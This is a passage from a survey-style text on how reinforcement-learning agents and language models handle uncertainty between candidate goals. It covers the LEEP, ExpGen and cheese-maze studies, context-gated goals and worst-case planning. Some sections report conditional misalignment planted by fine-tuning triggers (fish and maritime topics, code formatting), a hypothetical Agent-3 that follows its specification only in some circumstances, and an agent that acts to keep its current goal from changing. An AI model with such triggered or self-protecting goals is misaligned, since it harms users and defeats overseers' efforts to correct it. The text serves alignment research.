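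The second strategy is Thompson sampling with a new draw after each attempt, and it loses only 0.08 attempts to the best policy.

The square-root rule tries the less likely object more often than choosing in proportion to the probabilities would, because an agent that rarely tries that object will take very long to succeed when it is the true goal. The advantage over proportional choice is larger when beliefs are lopsided. If the coin has a probability of 0.99, proportional choice still takes two attempts on average, the square-root rule takes 1.2, and trying the coin and then the exit takes 1.01.

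These averages are accurate only if the weights are correct. If the exit actually counts in 70% of levels, the agent that tries the coin first needs 1.7 attempts on average instead of 1.4.

Ghosh and colleagues derived the square-root rule for an image task with the same structure. An agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses which of ten labels fits it. Each wrong guess gives a reward of −1, and the episode ends when the agent guesses right or has made 20 guesses. They trained DQN, the value-learning network from the previous section, on 10,000 pictures. It learned to repeat the same label at every step, so on a new picture it was either right on the first guess or wrong on all 20. Two other agents matched DQN in training and did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after a wrong first guess, and the other tried the labels in order from most to least probable.

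Ordinary training does not produce this kind of persistence. By the end of training, the agent's first guess was always right, so its score did not depend on what it would do after a wrong one. This would not matter in a task with only one guess, where the best policy is always to give the most probable label, as an image classifier does.

### When the best action is second-best in every candidate

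The otter robot can peek through the windows of all the enclosures, which finds the otters 95% of the time in any zoo. This option resembles the slow route in the coin example. Each candidate MDP has one correct way to read maps, and a robot that knew the correct way would find the otters every time, so peeking is not the best policy in any candidate. But a robot that reads only 80% of new maps correctly does better by peeking.

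Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best policy may not share a single action with the best policy of any candidate. Their example has two equally probable MDPs and three actions:

| Action | Reward in the first MDP | Reward in the second MDP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First switch | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Second switch | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |

Staying is the best policy on average, although it is wrong in both MDPs. Training one agent in each MDP and then combining the two, by sampling, voting or averaging their action probabilities, would never produce an agent that stays.

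The proof covers only policies without memory. If the agent can see its reward and remember it, it should try one of the switches. The first try loses 0.5 on average, but it reveals which MDP the agent is in, and the agent can then earn 1 at every later step. After two steps it is ahead, on average, of an agent that stayed. If the agent never sees its reward, memory doesn't help and staying remains best. So the best policy depends on what the agent can observe as well as on the candidates and their weights.

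A policy can also be very likely to be optimal and still do badly on average. Suppose there are two candidate MDPs. Switching earns 1 per step in the first, which has probability 0.99, and loses 199 per step in the second, which has probability 0.01. Staying earns 0 in both. Always switching is optimal with probability 0.99, but its average reward is 0.99 − 1.99 = −1 per step. Choosing between the two actions at random averages −0.5, and always staying averages 0. The voting rule would switch every time. Ghosh and colleagues prove that such cases exist however small the probability of the bad MDP is, provided the loss in it is large enough.

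Randomness can avoid the failures of a rigid policy, but it has to be in the right place, and many training methods add it everywhere. Suppose an agent without memory walks down a branching path with ten forks. The prize is equally likely to be at the far left end or the far right end, and after a wrong ending the agent starts again. The best policy tosses a coin at the first fork and then keeps turning the same way, so each walk succeeds with probability 0.5. If the agent also takes a wrong turn 10% of the time at each of the other nine forks, only 19% of its walks succeed. If it tosses a coin at every fork, about 0.1% succeed. An agent that always goes left never succeeds if the prize is on the right.

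### LEEP and the Procgen experiments

The exact Bayes-optimal policy usually takes too much computation to find, so in 2021 Ghosh and colleagues proposed an approximation called LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP). LEEP trains four networks, each on its own random sample of the training levels, drawn with replacement. The differences between the networks approximate the uncertainty in the posterior.

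LEEP then links the networks through a combined policy, which gives each action the highest probability that any of the four gives it, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Training penalizes each network for differing from the combined policy. In the earlier example, the coin network steps left with probability 0.9 and the exit network with probability 0.2. The highest probabilities are 0.9 for left and 0.8 for right, so the combined policy goes left with probability 0.9/1.7 ≈ 0.53. It acts decisively where the networks agree and nearly at random where they conflict. Since it has no memory, it can't work by elimination.

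The tests used Procgen, a benchmark of games that generate their levels automatically. Agents trained on 200 levels and then played new ones. Ghosh and colleagues chose four games in which earlier agents had done much worse on new levels than in training. They compared LEEP with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. LEEP scored higher in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and about the same in BigFish, where its results varied less between runs. After 25 million training steps, LEEP averaged 6.53 in Maze and PPO averaged 5.11. A solved maze is worth 10 points and an unsolved one nothing, so they solved about 65% and 51% of the mazes. In Dodgeball their scores were still even at that point. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO, but not LEEP, got worse at new mazes as training went on and ended below the random policy it started from.

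Several variants show which parts of the method matter:

| Variant | Result on new levels |
|---|---|
| Four networks trained without the penalty, then mixed | Better than PPO, worse than LEEP |
| Penalty kept, but averaging the probabilities instead of taking the highest | Worse than LEEP |
| Distral, an earlier method for learning several tasks at once | Learned the training levels faster, but did not generalize as LEEP did |

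The first variant is the closest to a plain posterior mixture. It helped, presumably because networks that disagree make the mixture less rigid. But separately trained networks can each rely on a strategy that the others don't share, and then no single policy can imitate them all. The penalty pushes them toward behavior that works across all four selections of levels. Scores also rose with the number of networks. In Maze, one network scored 5.11, two scored 5.85, four scored 6.53 and eight scored 6.91.

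Ghosh and colleagues added a recurrent network, which can remember earlier steps, to a PPO agent. The agent learned to identify its training level with more than 99% accuracy, but it scored 5.25 in new mazes, hardly better than without the network. Training had never left the agent uncertain, so it gave the agent no incentive to learn how to resolve uncertainty.

LEEP's gains are only indirect evidence for the theory. Ghosh and colleagues call the method a crude approximation that uses few samples from the posterior. The experiments compare algorithms, so LEEP could beat PPO for reasons that have little to do with Bayes' rule, such as its penalty reducing memorization in general.

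### Later results

Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, credit LEEP as the first method to substantially improve generalization in Maze. They argue that its weakness is taking random steps when the networks disagree, which is a poor way to explore a maze. They trained a separate network whose only goal was to visit as many different places as possible. This skill carried over to new levels much better than reward-seeking. With 200 training mazes, the gap between training and test performance was 1.7% for exploring and 38.8% for seeking the reward.

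The ExpGen agent follows an ensemble of reward-seeking networks while they agree, and otherwise explores until it reaches a place where they agree again. It solved 83% of new mazes, while the previous best was 66%. ExpGen is a practical way to act when the candidates in a mixture conflict, though it isn't Bayes-optimal. The agent can take an action that none of the candidates selects but that is likely to put it in a better position to choose between them.

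Other researchers have applied the epistemic POMDP to offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from recorded data and can't experiment during training. Most methods for this penalize actions that the data doesn't cover. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, illustrate the drawback with two slot machines. The data covers only the first, which pays out half the time. An agent with a strong enough penalty never tries the second. An agent that maximizes its average return over the posterior tries the second machine at test time, keeps playing it if it pays better, and otherwise returns to the first. This agent earns slightly less than the penalized one when the second machine is worse and much more when it is better.

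They then built a full algorithm, NEUBAY, on the same principle and tested it on 33 standard datasets. It performed about as well overall as the leading methods with penalties, and it achieved the best results to date on seven datasets. In the more realistic tasks, it did best when the recorded behavior was poor. This fits the slot-machine example, since an agent with records of good behavior has less to gain from trying something else.

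Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to language models in *Beyond Markovian*. In their example, a problem has four equally probable answers. A policy that can't react to feedback has an expected return of 1/4, while one that eliminates wrong answers always finds the right one and has an expected return of 1. They trained language models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems to switch strategy when an attempt seemed to be failing. These models outperformed models trained with standard reinforcement learning on several benchmarks and used up to 50% fewer tokens than one common method.

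In the theoretical comparison, the agent gets a reward after each attempt, but in actual use nobody tells the model whether an intermediate step was right. It has to infer this from its reasoning so far, which makes its evidence only as reliable as its judgment.

### When an agent can learn which goal is right

An MDP includes a reward function, so two candidate goals can be treated as two candidate MDPs. In the attempts game, the agent was uncertain only about its goal. It could eliminate an object without seeing its reward, because the level would have ended if that object had been the right one.

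Suppose instead that the level always lasts ten attempts, and that the agent earns 1 each time it reaches the right object but never sees this reward. The states now look the same under both goals, so memory doesn't help. The weights stay at 0.6 for the coin and 0.4 for the exit, and the best policy maximizes the weighted average of the two rewards. That policy is to go for the coin every time, which never finished in 40% of levels before. It now earns 6 on average, while alternating between the coin and the exit earns 5.

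The same contrast appears in the level with three routes. If the agent plays several levels in a row and sees its reward after each, the Bayes-optimal policy depends on how many levels are left. The agent takes the slow route if only one level is left and starts with the coin route if there are two or more. Starting with the coin route lowers its expected reward by 0.1 in the first level, but the agent learns from the reward which goal is right and then earns 1 instead of 0.7 in every later level.

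| Number of levels | Bayes-optimal policy, reward visible | Committed sampling, reward visible | Best policy, no reward visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.52 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 9.60 | 9.52 | 7.00 |

The Bayes-optimal policy for an agent with several possible goals differs from the best policy for their averaged reward only if the agent observes something that is more likely under some goals than others, early enough to act on it.

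Even then, the agent has to treat the observation as evidence about its goal. If the mixture weights express only an observer's uncertainty about a network with a single goal, the Bayes-optimal policy describes what the observer would want the network to do, but that is no reason to expect the network to do it.

In CoinRun, a level ends when the character collects the coin. An agent in the original coin experiment that reached the far wall and found the level still going therefore had evidence that the wall was not its goal. A Bayes-optimal agent that gave some weight to the coin would have turned back to look for it, but the agents that Langosco and colleagues let through the wall kept moving right. In training, every run to the right had ended with the coin, so the agents had never needed to learn what to do if they reached the end without finding it.

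## Switching between goals by context

An agent that switches between goals by context follows a rule, called a *gate* and written G, that assigns one goal to each context c. If R_g is the reward function of goal g, the agent in context c maximizes only R_G(c). An averaging agent instead maximizes Σ_g w_g × R_g, with the same weights in every context.

Both agents are special cases of one whose weights depend on the context:

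Σ_g w_g(c) × R_g

If the weights are the same in every context, the agent is averaging its goals. If each context gives one goal a weight of 1 and the others 0, the weights act as a gate. Many cases fall between these two. An agent in the coin example might give the coin a weight of 0.8 when the lamp is lit, and take the coin route, but a weight of 0.5 when the lamp is dark, and take the slow route.

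If the coin's weight rises evenly from 0 in the dark to 1 at full brightness, the agent goes to the exit when the weight is below 0.3, takes the slow route between 0.3 and 0.7, and goes for the coin above 0.7. Its route changes abruptly twice even though its weights change smoothly, so an abrupt change in behavior does not show that the agent has an all-or-nothing gate.

An observer can also mistake a gate for a random draw. If the lamp is lit in 60% of levels, an agent with a lamp gate goes for the coin in 60% of levels, as would a committed sampler that chooses the coin with 60% probability. Recording whether the lamp is lit would distinguish the two, and so would repeating one level many times.

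A gate can read its cue once or keep rereading it. *Contextual Control without Memory Growth in a Context-Switching Task* (2026) describes a gate deliberately built to keep rereading. An agent in a 9 × 9 maze sees the nine squares around it and a marker, A or B, that determines which of two goals counts. The marker changes once per episode, at step 25 or 30 in the cases tested, and the agent has to change its target. In the ten-step coin level, however, an agent that kept rereading its cue would end up where it started if the lamp went out after five steps, because it would walk five steps left and then five steps right.

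### What training leaves open about a gate

Suppose the levels differ in three ways: the lamp is lit or dark, the walls are red or blue, and the ceiling is high or low. This makes eight contexts. A gate chooses the coin or the exit as the goal in each one, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible gates. An agent using any of them gets full reward as long as the coin lies beside the exit.

A level with the coin and the exit far apart tests one context. If only the coin pays there, training removes the half of the gates that assign the exit to that context. After such levels in five of the eight contexts, 2³ = 8 gates remain. They agree on the five trained contexts and cover every possible combination of goals for the other three. More levels in the first five contexts would not eliminate any of these gates, so the prior determines which one the agent has. Even a developer who knew that the agent had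 exactly these two goals would be just as uncertain about when it pursues each.

Making the agent more capable does not solve this. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* cites a proof by Richens and Everitt that an agent that is robustly capable in an environment must have learned the environment's true causal workings. But the proof takes the agent's goal as given. An agent could understand lamps, coins and exits perfectly and still switch between goals in a way nobody intended.

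Training can also fail to teach an agent when to stop pursuing a goal. Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for opening chests in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. Each chest used up one key, so collecting every key was always useful. In new mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Training had never required them to stop collecting once they had enough.

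*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests a language-model agent in a grid world. The agent reliably fetched a key when it needed one, but keys that opened nothing also influenced its path. The paper conjectures that the model associates keys with progress, as in many games, and does not always suppress that association to follow the task in its instructions.

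### Weighted and if-else compromises

In *What goals will AIs have?*, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues give an example of each kind of compromise for their fictional future system, Agent-3. Under a weighted compromise, Agent-3 might trade off whatever training reinforces against the principles in its developers' written specification. They compare this to a person who balances career and family against helping strangers by giving 10% of their income to charity.

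Under an if-else compromise, Agent-3 might believe it is following the specification, having persuaded itself that the best way to do so is usually to pursue reinforcement. It would ignore the specification in 95% of circumstances and obey it in the other 5%, where the text explicitly forbids or requires something, even if that meant less reinforcement. Similarly, a person might believe they serve humanity but in practice think only about their career, until they see a child drowning nearby.

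Three of them estimated how likely each kind of compromise is to feature prominently in a true account of Agent-3's goals:

| | If-else compromises | Weighted compromises |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 80% | 40% |
| Thomas Larsen | 90% | 90% |
| Eli Lifland | 80% | 80% |

Weighted and if-else compromises can both feature prominently, so the numbers in a row can add up to more than 100%. The numbers are informal guesses from what Kokotajlo and his colleagues call a "scrappy poll", and they say they are extremely uncertain. All three think if-else compromises are likely, and they disagree mainly about weighted ones.

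In principle, an experimenter can distinguish an averaging agent from a context-switching one by changing the payoffs and the cue separately. In the coin level with the lamp lit, suppose the slow route's payoff falls from 0.7 to 0.5 under both goals. The averaging agent changes to the coin route, whose average payoff is 0.6. An agent whose goal depends on the lamp already takes the coin route, and would keep taking it even if the slow route's payoff rose to 0.99. Switching off the lamp changes this agent's route but not the averaging agent's.

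### Whether training produces conditional goals

The *behavioral selection model*, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2025, treats the motivations inside an AI system as competing for influence. A motivation succeeds if the actions it leads to in training cause the training process to preserve it. The general drive for reward and the set of narrow habits described earlier can succeed equally well, as can a long-term ambition that leads the system to perform well in training so that it can pursue the ambition later.

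Selection can favor a combination of drives. Suppose half the training tasks are coding and half are conversation. One drive earns 1 on coding and 0.8 on conversation, and another earns 0.7 and 1, so their averages are 0.9 and 0.85. A system that uses the first drive for coding and the second for conversation earns 1 on both, so training would favor it over either drive alone. A system that sought only reward would also earn 1, so which of the two training produces would depend on the prior. This model leaves out how a system might revise its motivations by reflecting on them, which could matter more than selection.

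Shard theory holds that reinforcement learning normally produces motivations that depend on context. On this view, reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and these tend to become active again in similar situations. The agent ends up with many *contextually activated values*, each of which steers it toward something that was associated with reward in the past. Several can be active at once and compete, so in this theory context mostly changes how much weight each value gets, rather than selecting a single value.

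Others expect capable agents to have one goal that holds in every context. They argue mainly that training favors compact solutions, and that a search procedure with one simple objective is more compact than a large set of situation-specific drives. Suppose, for example, that a policy's prior probability halves with each extra bit needed to describe it. If a policy with a gate takes ten more bits to describe than a single-goal policy, it starts with 1/1,024 of the single-goal policy's probability. This is a strong argument against any particular gate but a weaker one against gates in general, because there could be up to 1,024 such policies, and together they could be as probable as the single-goal policy.

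Supporters of contextual values also reply that a network can store one procedure that works out an objective from the situation, instead of storing a goal for every situation. This procedure may be as compact as a single goal. Their opponents answer that such a procedure amounts to a single goal. A person who wants to win tries to checkmate the opponent in chess and to score in football, but both are ways of pursuing the same aim.

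Whether this answer succeeds depends on whether the summary predicts behavior in new situations. Saying that a person wants to win predicts what they will try to do in a game nobody has seen them play, but saying that an agent wants the coin under a lit lamp and the exit in the dark predicts nothing about a level without a lamp.

### The cheese and the corner

According to Abdel Sadek and colleagues, Evan Hubinger proposed a maze in 2019 that could lead an agent to learn to seek a location instead of an object. Langosco and colleagues built such a maze, in which a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese that is always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese in random places, the trained agent ignored it and went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed randomly within a square region in that corner, varying the region's width from 1 to 16 squares.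 Agents trained with larger regions did better in new mazes, but they still used location as a proxy for the cheese unless the region was quite large.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) ran the agent trained with a 5 × 5 region in about 5,000 new mazes where it had to choose at a fork between the path to the cheese and the path to the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. The agents trained with regions one or two squares wide did not pursue cheese outside the top right 5 × 5 squares.

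Mini and colleagues then tried to predict the network's choice with a logistic regression, a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. Three distances raised the accuracy from 71.4%, which one gets by always predicting "cheese", to 82.4%. The network was less likely to reach the cheese when it was

- farther from the top right corner in a straight line,
- more steps from the fork,
- farther from the fork in a straight line.

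"Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network" concludes that the network pursues different goals in different contexts instead of choosing at random. The evidence against a purely random choice is good, but an agent with fixed goals and weights could also choose differently in different mazes. Suppose an agent gives the cheese a weight of 0.6 and the corner 0.4, and discounts rewards by 10% per step. If the corner is five steps away, it is worth 0.4 × 0.9⁵ = 0.24. Cheese three steps away is worth 0.44, so the agent goes to the cheese. Cheese ten steps away is worth only 0.21, so the agent goes to the corner.

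Two details suggest that the network was doing something else. Such an agent should care how far the corner is from the fork, but that distance alone predicted the choice no better than always guessing "cheese". It should also measure distance only in steps, whereas the network seemed to respond to cheese that was close in a straight line, even with walls in between. This straight-line effect is weak. Leaving out the straight-line distance from the fork lowered the accuracy of the predictions only to 81.7%, and the effect was absent or reversed in four of the thirteen networks that Mini and colleagues checked.

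The most important cue was the distance between the cheese and the corner. Without it, accuracy fell to 75.9%, and its effect had the same direction in all thirteen networks. The network therefore tended to seek cheese near the places where it had found cheese in training. *What goals will AIs have?* gives a simpler rule for a network of this kind, which is to go to the top right region and then to the cheese. That rule doesn't fit the 5 × 5 network, which reached the cheese in most of the mazes where the cheese was outside that region.

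Mini and colleagues also found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network tracked the cheese. Each channel is a grid of numbers. When the researchers replaced the numbers in those 11 channels with ones from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the network's most probable move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the other maze had its cheese in the same place. Raising a single number out of the 32,768 in all 128 channels was often enough to make the network head for the corresponding part of the maze, although places far from the path to the corner were harder to target.

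The researchers also recorded how the network's internal activity changed when cheese was present. Subtracting that difference made the network much less likely to seek the cheese, and adding a similar difference for the corner made it more likely to go there. Applying both changes at once produced both effects, so the two goals seem to depend on partly separate mechanisms. However, moving the real cheese redirected the network better than editing all 11 channels, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese. The study did not isolate a part that selects between the cheese and the corner.

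### Language models with two objectives

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained language models to act as a dispatcher who sees five ships and chooses one for a trading run. The dispatcher's motive can be to maximize profit or to follow a charter of seven rules. The researchers first trained the models on a large body of documents about dispatchers with one of these motives, then on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same ship.

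In new cases where the motives conflicted, the models mostly kept the motive from the documents. The model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the one that had read about profit chose the profitable ship 92% of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones that favored the opposite motive. After that, the first model followed the charter 13% of the time, and the second chose the profitable ship 46% of the time.

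Bayes' rule explains the direction of this change but not its size. The ambiguous examples don't affect the odds between the motives. Even if each of the 164 conflicting examples favored the opposite motive by only 1.1 to 1, together they would multiply its odds by 1.1¹⁶⁴, or about six million. An agent that had to have one motive or the other would then almost never act on the old one, but the profit-trained model still did so in nearly half of cases. The models seem to have kept some of both motives.

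To find out how the charter model combined its goals, Baines and colleagues varied how much more the charter's choice cost than the cheapest one. After training on ambiguous examples only, the model followed the charter about equally often at every price difference, as if it had a firm rule. After training with the 2% of conflicting examples, it followed the charter much less often as the difference grew, as if it were trading the charter off against money. A gate that used price as its cue could also produce this second pattern, though, and the results are averages over many cases.

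The training method mattered too. In another model, the charter documents raised charter-following choices by 34% over a control model after supervised training on ambiguous examples, but by only 8% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model could reason in writing, it often quoted the charter, sometimes word for word, and then chose the profitable ship anyway.

A small share of conflicting examples can also make a model behave differently in one context while leaving its ordinary behavior unchanged. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes that contained poison if and only if the dish contained fish, then asked them questions unrelated to recipes. When 20% of the recipes were poisoned, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip" 8.7% of the time and to a question about making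 quick money in the maritime industry 4.3% of the time. It never gave harmful answers to the matching questions about a road trip and about making quick money in general.

In the dispatch task, the single motive of seeking profit fits all 8,192 examples, including the 164 that conflict with the charter. No single motive fits the recipe task, because always adding poison fails on most recipes and never adding it fails on the fish recipes. Only a conditional rule fits every recipe, but the data did not determine how broad the condition should be. Every poisoned recipe contained fish, yet the model also reacted to boats and the sea.

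Dubiński and colleagues got similar results with insecure computer code, where the cue was the format of the answer. When the code made up 20% of the training data and ordinary helpful conversations made up the rest, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to general questions 22.3% of the time if its instructions told it to reply as a Python string. Without those instructions, the rate stayed below 0.4%, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. They also trained models on the code first and then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations, and the models still gave harmful answers when the prompt resembled code. The conversations did not contain the cue, so they did little to change how the models behaved when it was present.

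Developers can also describe a gate in a model's instructions. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), language-model agents were told to minimize emissions until a threshold was passed and then maximize profit, and they had to notice for themselves when it was passed. Most of the models strayed from the active goal at times, both before and after the switch. These goals came from a prompt, not training, but the result shows that a model can have a clear description of a gate and still not follow it reliably.

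### One utility function over contexts and outcomes

A switching agent seems to have two goals, but one function can describe both if it scores the context and the outcome together. For the lamp agent, the function U is:

| | Reaches the coin | Reaches the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp lit | 1 | 0 |
| Lamp dark | 0 | 1 |

The function U(c, o) equals R_G(c)(o), the score of outcome o under the goal active in context c. An agent that maximizes U behaves as though it had one goal, even if it goes for the coin when the lamp is lit and for the exit in the dark.

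The same trick works for any agent that always makes the same choice in the same context. One gives a score of 1 to whatever the agent does in each context and 0 to everything else, and the agent then maximizes the resulting function. Saying that an agent maximizes some function of context and outcome therefore doesn't rule out any such behavior. Take the eight contexts from earlier, with the same three routes in each:

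| Assumption about the agent | Possible patterns of behavior |
|---|---|
| One ranking of the routes in all contexts | 3 |
| The ranking depends on at most one of the three cues | 3 + 3 × 6 = 21 |
| The ranking can differ in every context | 3⁸ = 6,561 |

An observer who has seen the agent in seven of the eight contexts can predict its choice in the eighth under either of the first two assumptions. Under the third, the agent could still take any of the three routes. A single utility function is informative only if something limits how it can vary with context, such as a claim about which cue the agent responds to.

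The rewriting also adds a preference about the lamp that the agent's choices within each context don't reveal. Adding 4 to both scores in the "lamp lit" row doesn't change what the agent does in either context, but it makes the agent prefer a lit lamp, which matters if the agent can control the lamp. Suppose the lamp is about to change before the agent can reach anything, and the agent can keep it as it is by giving up 0.1 of its score. The final state of the lamp determines which row of the table applies.

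| Agent | Lamp lit, about to go dark | Lamp dark, about to light up |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizes U | Doesn't pay, goes to the exit | Doesn't pay, goes for the coin |
| Maximizes U with 4 added when the lamp is lit | Pays, goes for the coin | Doesn't pay, goes for the coin |
| Pursues the goal that the lamp currently selects | Pays, goes for the coin | Pays, goes to the exit |

All three agents behave the same way in every level where the lamp stays the same. The agent that follows its current goal tries to stop the lamp from changing, because the change would make it pursue the other goal. The agent that maximizes U has no reason to interfere, since it can score 1 whether or not the lamp changes. If the agent could never touch the lamp during training, its behavior in training would fit all three descriptions equally well.

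## Whether uncertainty between goals makes an agent cautious

Whether an agent acts cautiously when its candidate goals conflict depends on how it combines them. Suppose the slow route in the coin level is worth 0.55 under each goal instead of 0.7. The weights are still 0.6 for the coin and 0.4 for the exit, so the agent is as uncertain as before.

The table below compares averaging and committed sampling with two other rules. *Worst-case planning* chooses the option whose lowest payoff under any goal is highest. *Minimax regret* chooses the option whose largest regret under any goal is smallest, where regret is the gap between the option's payoff under a goal and the best payoff available under that goal.

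| Rule | Coin route | Exit route | Slow route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging (weighted average payoff) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 | Coin route |
| Committed sampling (chance of being drawn) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | Coin route 60%, exit route 40% |
| Worst-case planning (lowest payoff) | 0 | 0 | 0.55 | Slow route |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 1 | 1 | 0.45 | Slow route |

By their own weights, the averaging agent has a 40% chance of getting no reward, and the committed sampler has a 48% chance. The other two agents are certain to get 0.55. When the reward for the slow route was 0.7, the averaging agent also took it, but only because it had the highest average reward. It would not have given up any average reward to be safe. The two cautious rules ignore the weights, so they would choose the slow route even if the coin had a weight of 0.99.

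### Planning for the worst reward function

The robot in *Inverse Reward Design* plans for the worst reward function in a sample from its posterior, as described earlier. To get that posterior, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it treat the reward function that its designer wrote as evidence about the one she meant. It assumes that she checked her reward function in the training levels:

P(written reward | meant reward) ∝ exp(β × return)

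Here "return" is how much of the meant reward a robot would earn in training by pursuing the written reward, and β is higher for a more careful designer. If there was no lava in training, this probability is the same whether the meant reward for crossing lava is −10 or +10, so the robot stays as unsure about lava as it was before it saw the written reward.

If crossing a square of lava saves the robot 0.3 in travel penalties, its average gain is 0.3, but in the worst case it loses 9.7, so it walks around the lava.

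The number of draws affects how careful the robot is. If the posterior gives lava a 0.01 probability of being harmful, ten draws will all miss this possibility 90% of the time, while 500 draws will all miss it less than 1% of the time.

A robot's caution also depends on whether it looks for the worst reward function once for the whole path or separately at each step. Suppose one sampled reward function gives −10 for lava and +10 for ice, both unfamiliar terrains, and another gives the reverse. A path that crosses one square of each scores 0 under both functions, so a robot that judges whole paths treats it as harmless. A robot that takes the worst value at each step scores the path at −20. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the step-by-step method much more robust. They suspect this is because judging whole paths works only if a single sampled reward function penalizes every dangerous terrain.

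They tested the robot in Lavaland, a grid of dirt, grass and target squares in which lava covers 5% of the test levels and none of the training levels. There were four versions:

- In one, the robot could recognize every terrain, including lava, but its designer had not considered lava.
- In another, two sensors agreed in training but disagreed about lava, which looked like a target to one and like grass to the other.
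- In a third, the robot received only 50 numbers for each square, and the designer fitted a reward to those numbers from 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target.
- In the last, the designer trained a classifier on the same kinds of terrain and attached rewards to its output.

The robot touched lava in a substantially smaller share of runs when it planned for the worst case than when it took the written reward literally. With two sensors, for example, the worst-case planner went to a target that both recognized. The version with a classifier was much harder for every method, because the classifier had to label lava as something familiar and sometimes labeled it as a target. The results show that the idea can work, but not how well it would work elsewhere, because the grids were small and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose their planning method after comparing several in two of the versions.

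Worst-case planning also needs a reference point for each goal's payoffs. Adding 10 to every payoff of the coin goal doesn't change what an averaging agent does, but it makes the exit goal's payoff the lowest on every route, so a worst-case agent always goes to the exit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three ways to set the reference point. When they used the value of the starting position, the robot tended to stay where it was if its reward estimates varied a lot. Using the average result of the training levels worked best, which they attribute to the similarity between the training and test levels.

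A less extreme rule takes the average estimate and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the estimates are. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect in a small grid where the agent knows the reward of every square except one. The agent starts with a guess of −1 for that square and a standard deviation of 10, then watches an expert reach the goal once by a route that would make sense whether the unknown square was good or bad. From one corner, the agent can cut through the unknown square or go around it. Judged by average reward, cutting through scores 8.0 and going around scores 5.2. When the agent subtracts two standard deviations from the reward, cutting through scores only 2.7, so the agent goes around.

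The agent has the same posterior in both cases. If it subtracted one standard deviation instead of two, cutting through would score about 5.3, nearly the same as the other route. The evidence does not determine how many standard deviations to subtract, so someone has to choose how cautious the agent should be.

### Minimax regret in training

Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider regret across levels instead of across goals, assuming that one goal is right and that the training reward reflects it. If the coin and the exit are apart in 2% of levels, an agent that always runs to the exit has an average regret of only 0.02, which ordinary training may not correct. But its largest regret is 1, so minimax regret, under which an adversary picks the levels, rules it out.

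In the proof, the agent can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in every level and has no regret anywhere. The smallest possible maximum regret is therefore 0. Any policy whose maximum regret is within ε of this minimum has regret of at most ε in every level the adversary could have chosen, and so at most ε on average in deployment, however common each of those levels is there.

Worst-case planning across levels would not give this guarantee. If some levels cannot be solved at all, every policy has a worst return of 0, so good and bad policies tie under this rule. Unsolvable levels don't affect minimax regret, because the best policy also earns 0 there.

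The experiments used three kinds of maze: one where cheese usually lay in a corner, one where it usually lay on a dish, and one where the agent collected keys to open chests. With ordinary training, agents learned the right goal only when about 10% of levels distinguished the two goals in the corner and key mazes, or about 1% in the dish maze. In the corner maze, every method with an adversary succeeded when 1% of levels distinguished the goals. The most flexible adversary, which could edit levels and had access to the best possible score for each, succeeded in all three mazes even when only 0.001% of the original levels distinguished the goals.

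In practice, an adversary has to estimate the best possible score in a level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the highest score the agent had ever reached there, which failed in the key maze. The levels that separated the goals in that maze had few chests, so the agent rarely got a high score by luck, and its regret was underestimated. Training with the flexible adversary then did worse than ordinary training. They argue that more capable AI systems should make better adversaries, which is plausible but untested.

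This method removes uncertainty rather than making the agent cautious about it. Developers must be able to produce levels where the goals require different behavior and score them correctly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave cases where the right behavior in those levels is unclear to future work.

An agent could also apply minimax regret to its candidate goals, as in the table above. It would not need a reference point, since regret is measured from the best option under each goal, but it would still need a common scale. Its choice can also depend on an option it never takes. Suppose the slow route is worth 0.7 and the level gains a trapdoor worth 3 under the coin goal and −10 under the exit goal. The largest regrets are now 2 for the coin route, 3 for the exit route, 2.3 for the slow route and 11 for the trapdoor, so the agent switches from the slow route to the coin route.

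### What caution costs

An agent that plans for the worst case avoids unfamiliar things whether they are dangerous or valuable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, which the agent would avoid for the same reason as lava. If every route in a new level crosses an unfamiliar floor that might be harmful, and standing still scores 0 under every goal, the agent never moves. Standing still can also do harm, for example if a robot is blocking a hospital doorway.

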